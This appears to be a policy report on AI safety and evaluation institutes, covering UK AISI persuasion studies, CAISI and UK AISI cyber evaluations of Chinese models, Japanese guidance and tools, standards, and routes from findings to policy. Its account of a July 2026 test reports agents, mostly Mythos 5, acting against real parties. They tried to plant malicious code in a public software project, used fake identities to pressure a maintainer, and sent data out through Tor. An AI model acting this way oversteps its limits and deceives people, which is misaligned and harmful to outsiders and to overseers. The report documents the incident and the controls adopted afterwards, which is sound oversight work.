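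In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The study describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence between the AI and the canvassers is more certain.

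Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, with at most £1 at stake. A friend, a doctor or a politician speaking face to face might do better than these persuaders, and people who would never agree to such a conversation might react differently. The study supports the claim that AI is better than experts at this kind of conversation, but it provides much less evidence about whether AI could swing an election.

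An institute that experiments on people needs procedures that a laboratory for testing models may lack. An Oxford ethics committee and an internal board at UK AISI approved the four experiments, and all participants gave informed consent. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. UK AISI withheld most of the transcripts because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. The experiments took about seven months, so this kind of research is too slow to answer a minister's question about a newly released model.

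### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models since 2025. Its duties include assessing "adversary AI systems" and possible foreign influence through them, so it looks at more than technical ability. It found, for instance, that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese were heavily censored.

#### The method

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The developer could not have trained the model on the questions in two of the benchmarks. CAISI judged V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the leading American ones. It also found V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

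CAISI combines results from different tests using an approach based on item response theory, a statistical method also used in many school exams. It estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together, so solving a task that most models fail counts for more than solving an easy one. On CAISI's cyber scale, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance.

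This method can place models on one scale even if they have not all taken the same tests. But a model with few results gets a less certain score.

#### The latest evaluation

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment a week later, before the company was due to release the model's weights, and updated it on 12 August. The assessment appears to be CAISI's latest published model evaluation. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the centre's regular assessments stopped around August.

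Testers asked Kimi K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On another test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. Its average was close to that of Opus 4.6, which completed 16 steps on average and came out in February. By UK AISI's method for other open-weight models, this puts Kimi K3 about five months behind on this range. A minister needs to hear both that Kimi K3 was far behind and that it could take over a small network by itself, because a newspaper could accurately report either.

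#### How far to trust the results

The estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 is open to dispute. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months, and cites other estimates of an American lead of about seven months. These figures are close enough to say that V4 was roughly half a year behind, but they don't justify a policy that depends on the difference between six months and eight.

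CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is less certain than its scores for other models, because it comes only from the 41 browser flaws. The testers could run only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with each model.

A more basic criticism is that such tests can miss some problems. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report on Chinese AI, warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". For example, a test of hacking skill won't reveal that a model writes insecure code only in unusual circumstances, so an institute worried about that has to design a separate test.

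CAISI also has a stake in the comparison, because its mission includes advancing American leadership in AI. The two assessments it published in July, of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were both of Chinese models, so readers can't tell how American models would do in the same kind of public assessment. Joint testing with Britain helps because a second institute has to vouch for the results, but publishing equally detailed assessments of American models would help more.

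### What went wrong in July 2026

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents in a UK AISI cyber test acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs using seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
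| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of harm outside the test but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

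Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one bad run could lead to others. The testers had also turned off the developers' cyber safeguards and set an unusually hard task. They could not yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

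#### What UK AISI admitted

The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because UK AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. It had not told them what they were forbidden to do there. Out-Law, a legal news service, points to both decisions in its summary of the institute's technical report. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its limits. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions also went beyond their limits.

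On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute was not using a system designed to monitor the tests, and the behaviour had already been going on for up to three days. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. UK AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

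Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote more bluntly on 5 August that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* places the episode among several recent incidents that point to a wider problem with controlling agents. Both views are fair. The agents' behaviour was new and worth discovering, but a public body should not expose outsiders to such behaviour in order to discover it.

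#### What it changed

UK AISI said it was adding to its cyber ranges the detailed network controls that its other evaluations already had. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test. The institute is also introducing live monitoring that can block an action, as well as checks to confirm that the intended solution works. It told GitHub, the site hosting the software project, and other affected parties about the incident before or around publication. It also began auditing its past tests and said it intended to have the research organisation METR review the incident.

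Publishing so much was the right decision because other institutes can now avoid the same mistakes. It was also necessary, since an institute has to be open about its own failures if it asks companies to be open about theirs.

### Controls to have in place before the first test

A new institute can avoid most of this risk by starting with a closed range, a test network with no internet connection. If agents need software from the internet, staff can download it beforehand and keep a copy inside the network. The results may understate what an attacker with full internet access could do, but the institute can report that limitation. It should connect the range to the internet only when an experiment requires it.

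Before the first run of an autonomous agent, someone outside the testing team should check that each of these controls works.

| Control | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach only approved addresses | Try to reach an unapproved one from inside the test network |
| A monitor can see and stop forbidden actions as they happen | Stage a harmless forbidden action without warning the person on duty |
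| The task has a permitted solution | Ask a colleague to solve it using exactly the instructions the agent will get |
| The instructions say what the agent must not do | Ask someone new to the project to list the limits, and assume the agent may ignore them |
| Runs can't affect one another | Leave a file behind in one run and look for it in the next |
| A named manager approves the test again for each more capable model | Look for a dated approval that names the exact version |
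| Staff know whom to call if something escapes | Rehearse the calls to the developer, the national cybersecurity agency and an affected company |

Monitoring also has to cover all the hours the agents run. The behaviour in the British test began on a Saturday, and the alert that ended it came the following Tuesday. An institute that can't afford night and weekend cover should run its agents only when somebody is there to stop them.

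## Producing guidance, standards and shared tools

An institute can test only a few models itself. Most of the AI systems that people encounter in a bank, a hospital or an office are products another company built on one of those models, and that company has to do its own testing. An institute can help by publishing guidance, contributing to technical standards and giving away software. Japan AISI, a small secretariat inside a public agency, has put much of its effort into this work.

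### Japan AISI's guides

Japan AISI's main publication is its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, written for managers who build or supply AI systems and for the executives responsible for them. The first version came out in September 2024. A March 2025 revision extended the guide to cover images, and version 1.20, from July 2026, added coverage of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

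The guide covers ten general perspectives: harmful output, false information and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. For each, Japan AISI describes what a good system would do, what could go wrong and which questions a tester might ask. Its scope is much wider than UK AISI's because its readers are ordinary companies whose products can discriminate or leak personal data without threatening national security.

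For the latest revision, staff collected more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 documents, according to the summary of the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety (Version 1.20)*. They then added an eleventh perspective, "observation and control", for agents. They reasoned that limits set in advance won't prevent every mistake, so a company must be able to notice when an agent is making one, and a person must be able to stop the agent. The incident in UK AISI's cyber test less than three weeks later showed why both are needed.

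The guide has practical weaknesses. Several of its questions ask only whether a score is "acceptable", which leaves the hardest decision to the reader. The summary lists a test of whether an agent's output stays consistent over many exchanges with other agents, but the guide's section on robustness doesn't include it. Japan AISI lists an English translation of only the 2024 version, so foreign companies that rely on the translation are using a text that predates the work on agents.

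A companion guide covers red teaming. In March 2025 Japan AISI added detailed procedures and sample reports from a trial on a prototype system. These additions are more useful to a beginner than general advice.

Japan AISI then published guides for particular sectors, with one for healthcare in April 2026 and one for robotics in July, according to its list of publications. It also has working groups in both fields, where companies choose a use of AI and try out an evaluation on it. Sector guides make sense because the right answer often depends on the user. For example, a frank description of a dangerous drug dose may be appropriate in a tool for doctors but not in a homework helper.

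### Turning one question into a test

One of the guide's privacy questions concerns chatbots that look up documents before answering. If those documents contain personal information, can the company control what the chatbot reveals? Suppose an insurer has a customer-service chatbot that searches its customer records. The insurer and all the numbers here are invented. Its staff could test the chatbot like this:

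1. Define the failure. The chatbot must never give one customer's phone number or medical history to another.
2. Make a copy of the system and fill it with invented customers, each with a unique phone number, so that the test can't expose anybody real.
3. Write 40 questions that try to extract another customer's details, for example by claiming to be a relative.
4. Write 40 legitimate questions from customers asking about their own policies. Without these, a chatbot that refused to help anyone would pass.
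5. Write down the correct behaviour for each question, then ask each one five times.
6. Search the answers for the planted phone numbers. Use an AI judge to look for less obvious leaks, such as "she had an operation in March", and have a person check a sample of its decisions.
7. Fix the problems and run the whole test again.

Asking each of the 40 hostile questions five times produces 200 answers. If six answers contain a leak, the leak rate is 3%. But if all six come from the same two questions, those questions worked in six of ten attempts, and an attacker who found them would keep using them. The insurer should therefore look at the results for each question as well as the average.

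Even with no leaks in 200 independent attempts, the true leak rate could be as high as about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200) at 95% confidence. Repeated attempts at the same question aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The insurer can reduce it by writing more questions.

### The evaluation environment and its critics

Few companies have staff who can do this for every perspective in the guide. In September 2025 Japan AISI released free, open-source software, the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, to do part of the work for them. It tests chatbots and other systems that take in and produce text. Japan AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026) describes two kinds of test:

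- **Automated questions:** The software sends 258 questions to the chatbot, and an AI judge compares each answer with a description of how the chatbot should respond.
- **A checklist:** A person answers 92 questions about matters that a chatbot's answers can't show, such as who is responsible for the system.

The software combines the results into a score for each of the ten original perspectives. Companies can also import their own questions, such as the insurer's. There is no pass mark, because a level of safety that suits one use may be too low for another. Japan AISI intends the scores mainly for comparing the same system before and after a change.

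From October 2025 to March 2026, a task force of about ten companies, including Microsoft, Fujitsu and NTT, tried out the software and met monthly to discuss it. Their biggest complaint was that they did not know how much testing was enough to satisfy their managers, customers or auditors. Some wanted a fixed standard to measure themselves against. The companies also found it hard to justify spending on safety when the best result is that nothing goes wrong.

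Japan AISI is right not to set one pass mark for every chatbot, but it could adopt another of the task force's suggestions and separate failures that are never acceptable from those whose acceptability depends on how the chatbot is used. An average score can hide a dangerous failure, because the software gives every question in a company's own question set equal weight. A chatbot that responds politely to 24 insults and then explains how to make a nerve agent would score 96% on a 25-question set.

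The companies also found technical gaps. They suggested asking each question several times and using more than one AI judge, since a single judge may be biased. The software doesn't test attacks that work only over several turns of conversation, and it can't show which part of a complicated system caused a failure. Because the questions are public and may end up in training data, the institute will have to keep replacing them.

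Most of these criticisms are about what to build next. The task force did no development itself, but it planned to help draw up a list of improvements from fiscal 2026. The guide now includes a new perspective for agents, while the software covered only the ten original perspectives.

The task force was a cheap way to find out what users need, and other institutes could copy it. Its named members were mostly technology companies, so institutes that copy it should also include organisations that buy AI systems or represent the people affected by them. One member, Citadel AI, sells testing software and was a partner in a government-funded research project that, according to AIST's *Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement*, covered safety guidelines and international standards. Its expertise is useful, but a company that sells testing software has a financial interest in how much testing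 the guidance recommends.

### Inspect, the British software

UK AISI released its own testing software, Inspect, in 2024. Anyone may copy, change or sell it, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States.

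Inspect is a framework for people who write their own tests, whereas the Japanese software comes with questions and lets a company run them without programming. According to the programming blog youngju.dev (2026), an Inspect test has three main parts. The dataset contains the questions and the correct answers. The solver sets how the model works on a question, for example by answering at once or using tools over many steps. The scorer marks the result. Once someone has written a test, a colleague in another country can run it on a different model by changing one setting.

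This makes results much easier to compare, because the second tester can see exactly what the first one did and doesn't have to rebuild the test from a description in a report. But testers still have to choose the settings. The three scorers below, all available in Inspect, can mark the same answer differently. In this invented example, the correct answer is 42.

| Model's answer | Exact match | Correct text appears somewhere | AI judge |
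|---|---|---|---|
| "42" | Right | Right | Right |
| "I make it 42 in total" | Wrong | Right | Probably right |
| "It can't be 42, so it must be 47" | Wrong | Right | Probably wrong |

Two institutes can also use the same scorer and get different results if one allows the model more computing power, better tools or more attempts. Stating only that a model was tested with Inspect does not give readers these details. When an institute publishes a result, it should therefore publish the test file, the settings and the exact version of the model, unless the test is secret.

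Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like Inspect to become the standard tool for the whole testing industry, because it would lower costs for new firms and give British ones an advantage. That would need steady public funding, since companies won't build a business on software that the government might stop maintaining. A bug in shared software would also affect everyone who uses it, so a second team should write its own version of the test for important findings.

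### Guidance, standards and law

People often call all of these documents "standards", but they have different effects on a company.

| | Who decides the text | What happens to a company that ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | An institute or ministry | Nothing directly, though customers may ask why | Japan AISI's guides, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| Technical standard | Committees of a standards organisation | It can't get the certificate and may lose contracts | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages AI |
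| Legal duty | A legislature, or a regulator with powers from it | A fine or an order | The EU AI Act |

A document can become more binding without anyone rewriting it. A customer can make a voluntary standard obligatory by putting it in a contract. Under the EU's AI law, a company that follows certain officially recognised standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

Guidance can also gain weight in court. The Japanese task force consulted four outside experts, most of them lawyers, and concluded that companies would value the software much more if they could use its results to show that they had taken reasonable care. The current results can't support much of a defence, because the tests have no pass mark and serve mainly to compare a system with its earlier versions. For the results to count in court, Japan AISI will have to say which failures matter most and how often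 a company should repeat the tests.

#### How guidance becomes a standard

An institute usually begins by publishing a method as guidance and letting companies try it. If the method works, experts can take it to a standards organisation. For AI, the main international forum is a joint committee of ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations. Experts draft a text, the national members comment and vote on it, and each may then adopt it. Auditors can certify companies against some of the finished standards.

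Japan AISI staff help run the Japanese committee that reviews drafts of international standards before each vote. In fiscal 2025 one staff member chaired the committees drafting Japanese editions of two standards, one on assessing the impact of AI systems and the other on the auditors who certify AI management. Each committee met six times. ISO and IEC are also working on a framework for checking whether AI systems meet requirements, and on standards for testing and red teaming.

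Agreement on a standard among many countries often takes years, so a standard that names this year's attacks will be out of date before they vote on it. Guidance can be updated faster, as when Japan AISI revised its own guide after six months and again after 15. An institute should therefore keep lists of attacks and model-specific advice in guidance, and reserve standards for things that change slowly, such as what a test report must contain.

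National interests also play a part in setting standards. In a May 2026 talk, Japan AISI's director said that one of the institute's roles is to strengthen the country's competitiveness through international standards (Murakami 2026, *Introduction to AISI's Activities*). Other countries also use standards to compete, which is a good reason for a government to send its own experts to standards bodies. A country that stays away may later have to buy certificates based on rules written around other countries' products.

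#### What NIST and CAISI contribute

NIST has influence far beyond the United States because other governments build on its voluntary documents. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework was one of the sources for the Japanese guide. In 2024 Japan also published a translation and two "crosswalks", tables that match the framework's provisions with those of Japan's guidelines for businesses. A company that has followed one document can use a crosswalk to see what it still has to do for the other.

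NIST can influence other institutes quickly. In January 2026 it asked the public for information about the security of AI agents, and six months later Japan AISI based its definition of an agent on that notice. Ideas also pass from Japan AISI to NIST, whose website carries *AI-IRS*, Nimura's (2026) slides on Japan AISI's method for handling AI incidents.

CAISI contributes what it learns from testing models. Its draft guidance on measuring uplift, open for public comment in November 2026, is at the first stage of the process described above. Neither NIST nor CAISI can turn such a document into an international standard, because the American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, represents the United States in ISO.

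### The international network and its joint tests

In November 2024 ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At its fourth meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done. The new name describes its most useful work, which is finding out why two institutes can test the same model and get different results.

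The network ran three joint tests in its first year:

| Test | What the institutes tested | What they were trying to learn |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, faithfulness to a given text and several languages | Whether institutes could run a common test at all |
| Second, February 2025; full report June 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts | Whether safeguards and scoring work equally well in every language |
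| Third, July 2025 | AI agents, on data leaks, fraud and cyber tasks | How to test agents consistently |

The second test, which is the most informative about language, included widely used languages such as English and French as well as Kiswahili and Telugu, for which there is much less training data. The institutes found that safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. A country therefore can't assume that testing a model in English is enough to protect its citizens.

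The scoring varied as well. The institutes used AI judges and human markers, and the judges' reliability differed between languages. This can distort a comparison badly. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu. If the judge misses one in ten of the harmful answers in English but four in ten in Telugu, it will report 9% for English and 6% for Telugu. The model would look safer in Telugu only because the judge is worse at Telugu. (These figures are invented.)

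Translation causes similar problems. A literal translation of an English question about fraud may mention a bank document that doesn't exist in Kenya, and a model may then refuse or fail for the wrong reason. The institutes recommended adapting questions to each culture, testing the instructions given to AI judges and writing clearer rules for human markers. They also reuse one another's questions. Singapore AISI's *List of Datasets* includes a Cantonese version of safety questions from a Japanese working group.

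In the third test, the institutes focused on method rather than ranking the models. That was sensible, because an agent's result depends heavily on how the testers set up the task. Testers also have to read what the agent did along the way, since failing to commit fraud because it couldn't open a web page doesn't make an agent safe.

The network met again in India in February 2026 and published a document setting out points of agreement and open questions about AI evaluation. The document is useful to a new institute, which can start from what the others agree on, but it is still far from a common test whose results every member accepts. Britain and the United States produced one of the most detailed joint assessments of 2026, of Kimi K3, on their own. Two institutes with similar tools can respond to a new model within a week, which would be hard for ten.

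A small institute gains a lot from the network because it can learn from tests it could not afford to design. It can also offer something larger members lack, such as native speakers who can write realistic questions and check an AI judge's marking.

### Research grants

An institute can also pay outsiders to do research. UK AISI's Alignment Project, announced in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and other backers, funds research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Grants let the institute draw on mathematicians, economists and others who would not join the civil service, and the results of this research are usually public.

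Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI should not become a research funder, because it has to avoid overstretching its technical staff. Their concern is reasonable, since the people best qualified to judge applications and follow projects are often those who run the tests. Researchers who hope for another grant may also hesitate to criticise the institute's methods.

The best arrangement is for the institute to choose the research questions and lend a few experts to the selection panel, while an established research funder handles applications, contracts and payments. A new institute with only a few technical staff should wait before funding grants, since one competent tester is more useful to it than a small grant programme.

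## Getting findings to the people who decide

A tester who finds that an AI model can break into a company's network usually can't fix the problem alone. The developer can repair the model, ministers can propose a law, regulators can press the companies they supervise, and possible victims can improve their defences. The institute has to give each of them findings they can use, early enough for them to act.

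### The routes from research to policy

In its research agenda, UK AISI prioritises three routes for its findings. The first, "state awareness", is telling decision-makers in the British and American governments, national security agencies and other institutes what it has found. The second, "international protocols", is turning findings into good practice and standards for developers and governments. The third, being an "independent technical partner to labs", is telling developers about dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and sharing ways to reduce the risk. The agenda's list leaves out parliament, the only body that could give the institute legal powers.

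A new institute can plan with a longer list. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Route | Who receives the finding | Speed | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Ministers, officials, security agencies, foreign institutes | Hours or days | Internal notes that the public may never see |
| Published report | Anyone | Days for one model, months for a survey | A dated text that others can quote and check |
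| Warning to a company | The developer, or companies that attackers might target | Hours or days | Often none outside the company |
| Evidence to parliament | A committee, or a member who asks a question | Weeks or months | A public record |
| Advice on procurement or law | Officials who buy software or draft bills | Months or years | A contract term or a clause, rarely with its source |
| Help for a regulator | An authority with powers over an industry | Days for a letter, months for a rule | Letters and guidance that may cite the finding |

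Private briefing is the fastest route and the only one suited to secret details. In July 2026 a wider government reorganisation shortened this route in Britain by moving the AI Security Institute from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). In September Jade Leung became both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Someone with both jobs can take a finding to the prime minister's advisers the same day. But outsiders can't check what she tells the advisers, and the route may disappear when she leaves.

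Warnings to developers are hard to trace for a different reason. Wählisch points out that a company can mention government testing in its own report on a model without disclosing what the testers found, what the company changed, or whether the institute thought the changes were enough. The access agreement should let the institute publish at least a sentence on each.

Parliament has been a slow route in Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for a meeting with UK AISI in July 2026. In a September letter to the institute's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he complained that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date when members would be away. The institute can publish on a new model in six days, so it can answer a committee in less than two months. It should make answering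 committees part of one person's job.

Advice on procurement and law is the hardest to track. If testers advise a ministry not to let an AI agent approve payments, the advice may end up as one line in a contract. The institute should keep a copy of its advice and ask the ministry a few months later what it did in response.

When an institute has a serious finding, it needs to brief officials privately so they can start work quickly. It also needs to publish a report so everyone else can see what the government knew and when.

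### Tracing the Mythos finding

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published its test results on 13 April. These dates show which decisions could have drawn on the publication. In the table, "documented" means the people responsible for a decision cited the institute's work in writing. "Claimed" means a participant says the work played a part. "Timing only" means a decision followed the test but its published explanation doesn't mention the test.

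| Date in 2026 | Country | What happened | Link to UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | UK | Two ministers wrote to business leaders | Documented |
| 21 April | UK | The communications regulator wrote to operators of essential services | Documented |
| 24 April | Japan | Officials and financial firms agreed to set up a working group | Timing only |
| 15 May | UK | The financial authorities told firms how to prepare | Timing only |
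| May | UK | The institute joined a meeting on how the financial sector should respond | Claimed |
| 18 May | Japan | The government adopted a package of cybersecurity measures | Timing only |
| 8 June | Germany | The National Security Council approved an AI security institute | Timing only |
| July | UK | The Bank of England raised its assessment of cyber risk from AI | Documented for the institute's testing in general |

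#### Letters from ministers and a regulator

The quickest documented response took two days. In *AI cyber threats* (2026), an open letter to business leaders, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then security minister, cited the institute's test of Mythos as a reason to act. They asked company boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, obtain a government-backed security certificate and sign up for a free warning service.

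Six days later Natalie Black, a director at the communications regulator Ofcom, wrote to companies with legal duties to protect essential services. Her letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), linked to the institute's results and told the companies to assess the risks from frontier models "in line with your security duties". She created no new duty, but told them that an existing one now covered this threat. This was the closest the finding came to legal force in those first weeks.

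The ministers and Black cited the same AISI test in their letters but described the result differently. AISI had called Mythos Preview "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. The ministers called it "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed before, while Black called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. A company that received both letters could reasonably have been unsure how serious the threat was.

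The ministers also wrote that frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. The institute's post on Mythos doesn't contain that figure, so the ministers probably got it through a private briefing. UK AISI's earlier estimate of eight months was for the length of cyber tasks that models could complete, which is much narrower than "capabilities".

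Both letters left out the main limitation, that the simulated network had no active defenders. The caveat did reach the Bank of England, whose governor, Andrew Bailey, told a parliamentary committee in July that success in a simulation does not by itself show that a model can reliably attack well-defended targets (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). An institute can't control how others summarise its work, but it can give them two sentences to quote, one stating the result and the other its main limitation.

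#### The financial authorities

The Bank of England's first public reaction drew on Anthropic rather than the institute. Bailey said in April that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). He later asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, according to CMS's *AI and cyber risk* (2026). The request was sensible because Anthropic knew which weaknesses its model had found, but it meant regulators were learning about a product from the company that made it.

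On 22 April a group of financial firms and authorities, convened by the Bank, said the industry was "prepared" for the new models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). In May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement on what firms should do. The version the FCA published does not mention Mythos or the institute, and the authorities explain in a note that they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

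By the summer the Bank was less confident. Its Financial Policy Committee concluded that frontier AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability, and that firms and authorities should check whether their plans for recovering from a severe cyberattack were still good enough (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026*, 2026). The Bank's accompanying Financial Stability Report drew on UK AISI's testing, according to a summary by the banking trade body UK Finance (2026). Bailey also wrote that the institute had joined the May meeting of the financial sector's resilience group and that the Bank could draw on the institute's expertise. He is a credible witness, but he did not say which decision the institute's advice had changed.

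#### Germany and Japan

The German debate about Mythos and the banks links the decision to create an institute to the model, but Wählisch doesn't claim that the British test influenced the decision. Germany had already endorsed the idea of such institutes two years earlier. The test may have helped German officials argue for an institute, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

Japan moved faster than Germany. In a May 2026 survey of AI and security, Sumitomo Corporation Global Research reports that more than 30 companies and organisations took part in the first meeting of the public-private working group on cyber risk in finance on 14 May. Four days later the government adopted "Project YATA-Shield", a package of cybersecurity measures, and urged software suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure to fix weaknesses faster. The survey presents these steps as responses to Mythos itself.

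It also gives dates that are a reason for caution about crediting the British institute. The US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of five large banks on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. By 12 April the press was reporting urgent talks between British authorities and large banks. Both came before the institute published anything, although it could have briefed British officials privately.

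#### What the test added

Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos was dangerous, and the institute's contribution was to confirm this independently. The Japanese survey notes that some people had dismissed the company's warnings as exaggeration or advertising, and cites the British simulation in reply. On 14 April the programmer Simon Willison similarly wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that the institute's independent analysis backed up Anthropic's claims. Ministers asking every company in the country to spend money on security have a stronger case if they don't have to rely on a press release from the company selling the model.

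The documented effects were modest. Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that the steps they recommended were the same ones that protect against traditional attacks. Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007), a standard work on science advice, helps explain why ministers repeated the advice so quickly. Pielke distinguishes an "issue advocate", who argues for one course of action, from an "honest broker", who widens or clarifies the range of options. UK AISI's post on Mythos ended by recommending basic cybersecurity, which ministers could repeat at once because it required no new law, money or negotiation. Harder options, such as getting British banks early access to the model or setting legal deadlines for repairs, needed someone to compare their advantages and disadvantages.

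Basic security was good advice for the first week, but offering no other recommendation after that would be a mistake, because officials who receive only one may never learn that they had a choice.

### Who has to act on a serious finding

Nobody in Britain had a duty to respond to the Mythos finding, and UK AISI had no power to make the developer act. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told parliament on 28 April that the institute's role is to build evidence for government decisions, and that most AI should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament). In practice, the government asked banks, telecoms companies and ordinary businesses to protect themselves, while the developer's obligations stayed the same.

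That approach works for a product whose risks depend on how a customer uses it, but less well when a model can harm people who have never bought it. In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models and of a "power to stop".

Narayan had already announced in October that the government would consider amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. He also asked UK AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital ministry to work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. These plans followed the summer's incidents with agents, so their only connection to the April test is that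 they came after it. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even the duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims.

#### The European Commission's powers

The European Union can do much more. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act let it take these steps:

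1. Require the provider to hand over documents and information.
2. Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents don't settle whether the provider is complying or if the model may pose a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through a technical connection or to source code.
3. Open a dialogue with the provider and make any commitments it offers on systemic risk binding.
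4. Require the provider to comply with the rules, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses access, up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the AI Office to a "systemic risk", which is roughly a risk that comes from the most capable models and could do large-scale harm across the EU. These alerts give outside researchers a way to start the process.

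These powers cover only models on the EU market, and using them may be slow because the Commission has to build a case that will survive in court. If that takes a year, the provider may already have replaced the model.

#### What the United States does

The United States combines voluntary testing with occasional strong intervention by the executive. In May 2026 officials were preparing an executive order under which developers would submit advanced models up to 90 days before release, according to the Sumitomo survey. President Trump postponed signing it on 21 May. In the order he issued in June, he asked developers for early access.

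Yet the government can stop a model from spreading without such an order. In April, according to press reports cited in the survey, officials objected when Anthropic considered giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. They worried that this would spread an offensive capability and leave less computing power for the government's own use. The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further.

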